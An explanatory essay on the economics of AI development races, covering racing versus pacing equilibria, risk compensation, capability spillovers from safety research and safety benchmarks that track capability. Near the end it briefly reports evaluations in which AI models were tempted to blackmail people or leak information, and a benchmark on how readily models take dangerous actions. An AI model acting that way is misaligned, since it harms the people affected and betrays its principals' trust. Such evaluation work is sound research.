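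They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains why in an article by her school, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a firm does not protect itself by letting a rival go first if ruin is equally likely whoever does.

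Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. An invented example reproduces this pattern. Suppose a firm's chance of causing doom if it wins equals the share of its resources it puts into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, doom is worth -1 to every firm, and firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. A firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 5 percent a year, or 50 percent a year if it had ten times the resources.

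| Number of firms | Average value of AGI to each firm | Risk of doom from AGI | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.14 | 23.9 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Three | 0 | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Five | −0.12 | 26.7 percent | 28.2 percent |

With two firms, AGI is worth having, and impatience leads each firm to skimp on safety to get it sooner. When the firms have more resources, AGI arrives soon anyway, so they have less reason to skimp. With five firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, so each has a reason to slow down and postpone the loss. But the more resources its rivals have, the less one firm can delay AGI by slowing down, so extra resources lead all of them to race harder.

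A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with two firms and less dangerous in one with five, although it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see a role for a safety-first government project, which could lead private firms to be more careful.

More competitors do not increase recklessness in every model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. Early deployment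 is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### When firms would pace themselves

A firm may be more willing to slow down if its rivals can see that it has done so and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asking when two firms that care only about profit would develop AI at a safe speed without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. It can change its speed at any moment, and its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm 1 earns

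profit = e^(α × A₁ − β × A₂)

so its profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, above the threshold. Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, meaning that both advance at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at rate α − β until a disaster. The value of each path, as a multiple of the initial profit rate, is

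pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that races gets at least the value of racing, whatever its rival does, because the rival can never overtake it.

Above this cutoff both firms would prefer to pace, but racing may still be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows down to speed g for a moment, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Slowing down is worthwhile only if

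λ > (1 − g)α

This cutoff is higher because the firm gets nothing in return for slowing down. When both firms slow down, each also benefits from the other's restraint, at the rate (1 − g)β.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If a unit of time is a decade, they correspond to hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year, and racing raises a firm's profits at 20 percent a year if its rival stands still.

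| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Only pace |

When the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the changing hazard.

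In their example, the effective hazard is 9 percent a year and the discount rate is 30 percent. Pacing together is worth 4.0 years of initial profit to each of two tied firms, and racing is worth 3.45, but neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone. A firm that is a year of full-speed progress ahead of a rival that always races gets 3.45 if it races too, and only 3.40 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races.

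In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. If the gap between the firms is small enough, a leader at the threshold paces while its rival catches up, and then both pace. If they are tied slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up. But if they are too far above it, they race forever, because during a long pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year and the other values unchanged, two tied firms would pause for at most about 15 months. Firms that start too late may therefore race, even if they would have kept to pacing had they started earlier.

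Pacing may be harder in practice than in the model. The model has only two firms, safety progresses at the same rate whatever they do, and they can avoid the danger completely by staying at the threshold. On the other hand, the firms consider only their own lost profits, and they would be more willing to pace if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

The cutoffs also rise with the profits from faster development. If racing would triple a firm's profits each year while its rival stood still, α is about 1.1. With g = 1/2, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches about 0.55 a year, or a 42 percent chance of disaster within a year. Firms that expect such large profits may keep racing at risks that society would find intolerable.

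### Faster safety research and hidden models

Faster safety research raises g, which lowers both cutoffs. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. If firms can safely advance at 90 percent of full speed, they gain little by racing. With a constant hazard, any given danger would eventually be enough to rule out the racing equilibrium as g approached 1.

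But faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because the racing firms stay closer to the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, the firms face very little danger for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect on profits is at least as large as the effect on danger, so faster safety research never makes pacing harder to sustain. They also show that under this hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1.

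Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above the threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing is an equilibrium for any κ up to about 7.5 when g = 0.5, and up to just under 4.8 when g = 0.9. This upper bound on κ falls to 4 as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore removes the racing equilibrium if κ is 6, but no increase in g short of full speed removes it if κ is 3.

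A firm also has to know whether its rival is pacing. Companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, and the lead lasts even if the rival then races too.

Whatever the lag, firms do not pace if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain pacing if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With a decade as the unit of time and the earlier values of α, β, g and r, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 10 months at a constant hazard of 6 percent a year, about two years at 7 percent, and about six years at 9 percent. Hidden models therefore matter most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

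Firms can shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator report on their internal models. This information allows the two firms to deter each other from speeding up, because each can respond after its rival does so. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and use information to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win.

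### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the motives that lead companies to race. Gan extends his single-developer takeoff model to three AI companies. Each chooses what constant share of its computing power it devotes to capability research, while the safety share is fixed at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Without one, each keeps its ordinary business and one also wins a prize, such as commercial leadership. Every month of head start raises a company's odds of winning. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, up from one third with no lead.

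Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that another month of delay would remove. In his main scenario, V gets smaller as companies slow down. Competing companies therefore slow down only until

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how strongly the prize depends on speed. A company balances its own share of the hazard, V/N, against the discounting and the chance of the prize that it loses by waiting. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula. If one rule bound all the companies, they would slow down until V = r, because the prize would still go to one of them and they would count the whole hazard.

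In the main scenario, N = 3, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The minimum reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a company to accept another month of delay has three parts:

| Motive to go faster | Contribution per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting of later profits | 0.25 percent |
| Counting only a third of the hazard the company adds | 0.50 percent |
| Improving the chance of winning the prize | 7.5 percent |
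| Total | About 8.3 percent |

The prize accounts for most of the total partly because of how Gan chose κ. He set it so that competing companies would put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, as in the single-developer scenario. At that share, another month of delay would remove 8.3 percent. Discounting and shared danger account for only 0.75 percent, so he attributes the rest to the prize. He did not measure how much real companies value the prize.

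He then removes the motives one at a time and calculates how the race changes.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
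| One rule binds all the companies | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Going from racing to a common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of this reduction if it is done first, but only 39 percent if companies already count all the hazard they add, because that has already lowered the risk. Neither order is more correct, and the average of the two shares is 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, so shared danger then matters more than the prize.

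A common rule that makes takeoff last 69 months may not be possible if a foreign rival keeps developing AI. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk only to 47 percent. The rule maximises the companies' combined profits without counting everyone else's losses, so it is not necessarily the best for society.

In Gan's scenario, the risk rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds the same amount of hazard, companies may put less into capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five companies.

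Restraint by one company reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three lowers its capability share to 0.06 percent, the other two lower theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if all three followed it. Dziuda and her co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to safety. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the prize. If the prize is small compared with each company's ordinary business, a modest slowdown by one company leads its rivals to speed up.

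The way each model represents danger also helps explain why Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful than Gan about restraint without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on how close the most capable firm is to the threshold, so a leader can remove it by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, each company's AI adds its own hazard, so a company that slows down still faces the danger from its rivals. Companies in Gan's model also choose one share for the whole period and cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does.

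Publishing research could slow the race even without a rule limiting its speed. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each company's research would raise the hazard for the whole industry. Gan shows that the companies would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But delaying publication would give companies back part of their head start, keeping research secret would restore the motive to race, and foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

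In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and it has no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could reduce the risk by increasing safety work, although companies might respond to the added safety by speeding up.

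## Checking whether cheaper safety lowers risk among competitors

When safety research makes AI less dangerous at a given level of performance, its direct effect is to lower the risk, provided developers carry on as before. But developers may respond by building more powerful systems, moving faster or deploying sooner, and new developers may enter because the field looks less dangerous. Offsetting a safety gain in this way is called risk compensation.

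Suppose the danger at every level of performance falls by 1 percent, and developers respond by raising performance by x percent. If each extra percent of performance raises the risk by y percent, cheaper safety increases the total risk when

x × y > 1

For example, if risk grows with the square of performance, y is 2, and developers cancel the whole benefit by raising performance half a percent. New entrants can also cancel it. If one developer's cumulative hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and this leads two others to enter with hazards of 0.05 each, the total rises to 0.15.

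### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this response in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive web app of the model with Trager, describes the model with a curve showing the highest performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids a disaster.

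A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Competition may then push developers to increase performance until they are taking as much risk as before.

Companies can't respond to cheaper safety by raising performance if they already work at the limit of performance, where any further gain is prohibitively expensive. Every safety improvement then lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already at this limit. More careful companies have held back on performance, so they can still raise it. In one case that Modeling Cooperation plots, small improvements have no effect on total safety until companies reach the limit, and further improvements then make AI safer.

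In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises the total risk. This happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular rule for who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

### An example with two developers

An invented example shows both outcomes. Two equal developers each choose a performance p between 0 and 1. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability c × p. Safety research lowers c, the probability of disaster when the winner chooses p = 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0 unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −1. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance, and a developer with a lead of 0.1 has a 55 percent chance of winning.

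If one developer raises its performance by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 − cp. In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by cε, and each disaster turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The gain and the cost balance when

(1 − cp)/2 = c, or cp = 1 − 2c

The risk, cp, therefore rises as c falls, until both developers reach the limit at c = 1/3. Below c = 1/3, the risk equals c.

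The last column of the table is for careless developers, who consider a disaster no worse than losing. They work at the limit in every row.

| Danger at the limit, c | Performance of careful developers | Risk with careful developers | Risk with careless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 0.22 | 10 percent | 45 percent |
| 40 percent | 0.5 | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| 33 percent | 1 | 33 percent | 33 percent |
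| 20 percent | 1 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Research that lowers c from 45 to 40 percent doubles the risk from careful developers and reduces the risk from careless ones. Careful developers end up safer than they started only if research brings c below 10 percent, a cut of more than three quarters. The developers can also lose from a smaller breakthrough. Each expects a payoff of 0.35 when c is 45 percent and a payoff of zero when c is 33 percent, but neither gains by holding back alone.

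Modeling Cooperation warns that the result depends on the rule for winning. If a developer's chance of winning is instead its share of the two developers' combined performance, careful developers keep the risk at exactly 20 percent until c falls below 20 percent. Under this rule, risk compensation cancels small improvements but never increases the risk.

Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of a race between states. When the states are not deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer are "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous but also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because very hostile states already use the most powerful technology they have.

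### How much companies take back in later models

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that companies partly offset the benefit of more productive safety research by racing faster. A 25 percent increase in that productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the three racing companies kept the same speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements that Gan tests, the companies offset between 26 and 34 percent of the risk reduction.

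He also considers a rule that raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. If the speed of development didn't change, his equations imply that the risk would be about 46 percent. But the companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, so development speeds up and the risk is 54 percent. If the audits in the White House accord led to this much extra safety work, faster development would cancel about a quarter of the benefit.

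Racing companies offset fairly little of the safety gain by speeding up, because they have little reason to slow down even without it. A 10 percent improvement in safety research reduces the value of another month of delay by only 2 percent at racing speed, but by 33 percent at the slower speed that a common rule would set. A regulator setting the best common rule would therefore also let companies speed up after a safety breakthrough, though the risk would still fall.

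In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If safety measures come to require less loss of usefulness, a developer that always gives up the same amount puts the whole improvement into safety. But a developer that weighs safety against usefulness may use part of the improvement to make its AI more useful.

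### Cheaper computing power

A government could also try to help by making computing power cheaper, since developers need it for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance:

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

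A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow with computing power. θ is the strength of the tradeoff. If it is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes AI more dangerous if θ is larger than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster quadruples its computing power for both safety research and performance. With θ = 1.5, the chance falls to 86 percent, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety research removes. With θ = 0.5, the chance rises to 93 percent.

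A subsidy to one developer also changes its rival's behaviour. The table shows when it is safer to subsidise a particular developer, according to Jensen and colleagues.

| Who gets the subsidy | When it is the safer choice |
|---|---|
| One developer, with a subsidy so large that rivals cannot compete | Whatever the strength of the tradeoff, if developers lose something in a disaster and value performance only for winning |
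| The developer that is better at producing performance | When the tradeoff is strong enough; if only the winner can cause a disaster, any positive θ is enough |
| The developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve | When the two disagree greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster |
| The developer that thinks a disaster would cost more | Only in some cases; subsidising the less worried developer is often safer |

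A subsidy to the leader can relieve it of competitive pressure and let it spend more on safety. When the tradeoff is weak, however, the subsidy may mainly make the laggard cut corners on safety. When the tradeoff is very strong, giving no subsidy is safer than subsidising either developer.

If the more worried developer gets the subsidy, its less worried rival cuts safety to keep up. If the rival gets it instead, the rival can afford more safety, and the worried developer still sacrifices little safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so the patterns are not proven in general. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not especially promising. Discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because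 they reward safety directly.

### A technique that leads to early deployment

Binder warns that spreading safety techniques can cause another form of risk compensation. A shared technique can lead a self-interested government to deploy a superintelligence too early if the technique lowers the risk below the roughly 9 percent the government accepts, but not as far as the 1 percent that would be best for humanity.

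Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 20 percent to 8 percent, and the government deploys immediately. Without the technique, the risk would have fallen by 10 percent a year, and the government would have deployed about eight years later at a risk of almost 9 percent. Sharing the technique therefore does no harm in this case.

The technique does harm if the decision would otherwise have improved during those eight years. Suppose that after five years, governments would have agreed to wait for the 1 percent standard. Nobody would have deployed by then, because the risk would still have been 12 percent. Reaching the standard would take 29 years in all, with about a 4 percent chance of failure, including the background danger. By triggering deployment before the agreement, the technique doubles the chance of failure to 8 percent.

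### Safety that postpones a failure

Safety work might backfire even if nobody chooses to take more risk. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so it makes her fall worse. If AI is certain to fail eventually, and safety measures only postpone the failure until AI is more powerful, those measures increase the damage.

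The argument depends mainly on failure being certain. If safety measures reduce the chance that AI ever fails from 100 to 60 percent but make a failure 1.5 times as bad, expected damage falls by 10 percent, whereas if they make a failure twice as bad, it rises by 20 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve quickly enough, because it relies on fallible people and equipment, and because each step towards perfection is harder than the last.

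They also discuss measures that limit the damage from a disaster, but these can encourage developers to take more risk. In the two-developer example with c at 45 percent, suppose such measures halve the loss from a disaster, from 1 to 0.5. Careful developers then raise the risk of disaster from 10 to about 33 percent, and each one's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

### Evidence from other technologies and from AI

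In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of these and other safety measures found little or no such effect. The evidence for it is stronger in NASCAR racing, which resembles an AI race more closely than ordinary driving does because driving slightly faster can decide who wins. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, also notes that safety features can lead operators to take more risk.

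The number of people who use a technology can affect total harm more than how carefully each of them behaves. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if nobody could build reliable aeroplanes, few people would fly, so few would die in crashes. A modest improvement in safety could increase deaths by making flying popular. To use invented numbers, 100 flights that each have a 1 percent chance of crashing produce one crash on average, while a million flights that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance produce ten. Once nearly everyone who wants to fly is flying, further improvements mostly save lives.

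AI companies may be going through something similar. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company thought the model also carried the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would.

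This is what risk compensation would look like, but it doesn't show that better alignment caused the greater autonomy. The model was also more useful, so customers might have given it more autonomy anyway. To measure risk compensation, researchers would need to know how much autonomy customers would give an equally capable but less aligned model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. If one developer uses a safety gain to move ahead, its rival may therefore become less careful. The experiment did not make safety cheaper, so it cannot show how much of a safety gain developers would offset by taking more risk.

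### Research that is harder to offset

Developers can't easily offset the safety gains from research on systems that they would deploy at full power anyway. They also have less opportunity to offset these gains if the research is ready only shortly before deployment, because building a more powerful system takes time.

Researchers can also make a weaker system safer without doing the same for stronger ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest this as a way to encourage states to choose a less powerful technology. In the two-developer example with c at 45 percent, suppose a technique removes all danger up to a performance of 0.3 but none above it. Both developers then choose 0.3, and the risk falls from 10 percent to zero. Both reach a higher performance than before, but if they went beyond 0.3, the risk would jump to at least 13.5 percent.

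Measuring danger can lower risk without making any system safer. If careful developers think c is 30 percent when it is really 40, they work at the limit and the risk is 40 percent. Once they learn the truth, they halve their performance and the risk falls to 20 percent. But measurement raises the risk if developers have overestimated the danger. Those who think c is 45 percent when it is really 40 run a risk of 9 percent, which rises to 20 percent when they learn the true value.

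A limit on performance protects the gains from any kind of safety research. If a regulator caps both developers' performance at 0.22, lowering c from 45 to 40 percent reduces the risk from 10 to 9 percent instead of doubling it.

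## Judging research that advances both safety and capability

Safety research can make AI more dangerous even if no developer responds to it by taking more risk. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and profitable. The capability progress that safety research causes in this way is called a capability spillover.

Suppose a project adds ΔS to safety progress and ΔC to capability progress. Let p_S be the rise in the chance of survival from each unit of safety progress, and p_C the fall from each unit of capability progress. For small changes, the project helps on balance if

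p_S × ΔS > p_C × ΔC

### Months and percentages

In a deadline model, safety research must finish before dangerous capability arrives, so the outcome depends on the gap between those two dates. A project that moves each date by a fixed number of months therefore helps if it brings the safety date forward by more months than the capability date. In the constant-rate version, safety research finishes first with probability a/(a + b), where a is the safety rate and b is the capability rate. This probability depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a project helps if it raises a by a larger percentage than b.

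These tests can give different results when safety is far behind. Suppose safety research would take 40 years on average and dangerous capability 10, so safety has a 20 percent chance of winning. A project speeds up safety research by 2 percent and capability research by 4 percent. It shortens the average time to safety by 9.4 months and to dangerous capability by 4.6 months, so it passes the test in months. But it fails the test in percentages, and safety's chance of winning falls to 19.7 percent.

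The 40-year average includes many cases in which safety research would have taken a century. A 2 percent speed-up saves two years in those cases, but dangerous capability almost always arrives long before the research is finished. The project can change the outcome only when the race is close, and in this example close races end after eight years on average. Over eight years, a 2 percent speed-up saves about two months and a 4 percent speed-up saves about four.

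If the project instead took 9.4 months off safety research and 4.6 months off capability research, regardless of how long each lasted, the chance of winning would rise to 20.8 percent. The right test therefore depends on the kind of research. Completing a step that every solution needs saves a roughly fixed amount of time, while a tool that all researchers use speeds up their work by a percentage.

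The percentage test is easier to pass when the safety field is small. If capability research is 20 times as large as safety research, and progress in each is proportional to effort, a project that adds the same amount of useful work to both raises the rate of safety progress by 20% for every 1% it raises the rate of capability progress.

In the main scenario of Gan's graded model, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A project that brings every level of capability forward by a month leaves one less month of that research before each level is reached, so its own results must remove at least about 8.3 percent of the hazard to make up for the loss.

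### What to count as the capability gain

Some of the gain from a research project would usually have come without it. Suppose a project discovers a technique that makes capability research 10 percent faster, and somebody else would otherwise have discovered it two years later. The project then brings dangerous capability forward by only 2.2 months, however long developers use the technique. If the technique also makes safety research 15 percent faster, discovering it two years early likewise saves only 3.1 months of safety work.

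The effect of a spillover also depends on who gets it. Suppose it saves three months for any developer that uses it. If only the leader has it, dangerous capability arrives three months sooner, unless the leader uses its longer lead to pause. If only a rival six months behind has it, the first dangerous system arrives on the same date, but the leader's lead shrinks from six months to three, which also halves the longest pause it can take without being overtaken.

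Stronger models may also help safety research. If a share w of safety progress comes from the arrival of stronger models and the rest from time, bringing capability forward by a month costs only 1 − w months of safety work. With m_S and m_C for the months saved on safety and capability, after the other two corrections, the test becomes

m_S > (1 − w) × m_C

A project that saves three months on safety and four on capability fails if w is zero and passes if w is above a quarter.

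Some researchers want to speed up particular capabilities that help with alignment. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that current models are aligned well enough that ordinary capability work, such as making AI graders harder to cheat, would make them better alignment researchers. But *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capability research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research.

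Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, reject the idea that safety researchers need to advance capability themselves, because many others already do that work and safety researchers can use the results when they arrive. In the terms used here, w may be large, but a safety researcher's contribution to it is mostly progress that would have come anyway.

### Attempts to measure the side effect

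Hendrycks and Mazeika call spillovers "capabilities externalities" and propose that researchers measure them in every safety project by reporting both how much a method improves a safety measure and how much it changes general performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models are usually better at detecting anomalies, so a method makes a distinct contribution only if it improves detection by more than its effect on accuracy would predict.

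Their test cannot show whether a project lowers risk overall, because nobody knows how many points gained in anomaly detection make up for a point gained in accuracy. It also doesn't measure commercial effects. A method may leave scores on every capability test unchanged and still speed up AI development by leading to a product that attracts investors.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how safety is measured. They gave each of 27 base models (trained only to predict text) and 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests. This score is the single scale that best captures how the models differ, and it accounts for 71 percent of the variation among chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matches their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical,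 and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79 percent |
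| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −28 percent |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinions back | −67 percent |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 percent |

For comparison, the capability tests for chat models have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a company could train a bigger model and present the higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The result can depend on the choice of measure. For example, two common ways to score whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy have correlations with accuracy of 20 and 96 percent.

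These correlations show whether more capable models do better on a safety test. They do not measure spillovers, which are the effects of safety research on capability. The correlations are still useful for the first correction above, because if scaling up models will solve a problem anyway, research on that problem adds less safety than its immediate results suggest.

Later studies suggest caution about correlations based on only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. On one benchmark, a model's ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when 18 were tested. In fictional scenarios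 that tempted models to blackmail people or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak link between general capability and how readily models take dangerous actions. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. On tests like these, developers cannot rely on capability progress to improve safety.

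### The dispute over learning from human feedback

Much of the argument about spillovers concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He expected it to fail eventually, because people cannot reliably judge actions they do not understand. He wanted to get the simple version working so that researchers could study those failures and develop better methods, such as having AI systems help people judge.

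In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training models on users' preferences could make the models more capable in general, because "users prefer smarter models". That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that human feedback was not yet very important commercially, that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other researchers would have adopted human feedback once it became profitable. He expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capability progress, since they are few and are not trying to speed it up. He also thought that avoiding the technique would create an overhang, in which people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly.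 His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic in the comments credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The critic thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies less careful than the existing AI companies. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good language models had become.

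Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put yearly investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was a 2 to 5 percent increase. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money aimed directly at human-level AI speeds it up more than other AI investment does.

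At the rate in Gan's model, one to four weeks of safety research removes 2 to 8 percent of later hazard, and 8 to 16 weeks removes 15 to 27 percent. If RLHF were responsible for the whole effect of ChatGPT, it would have to reduce later hazard by these amounts. The lower range is plausible for a technique that later alignment methods build on, but the upper range is a lot to expect from a single technique.

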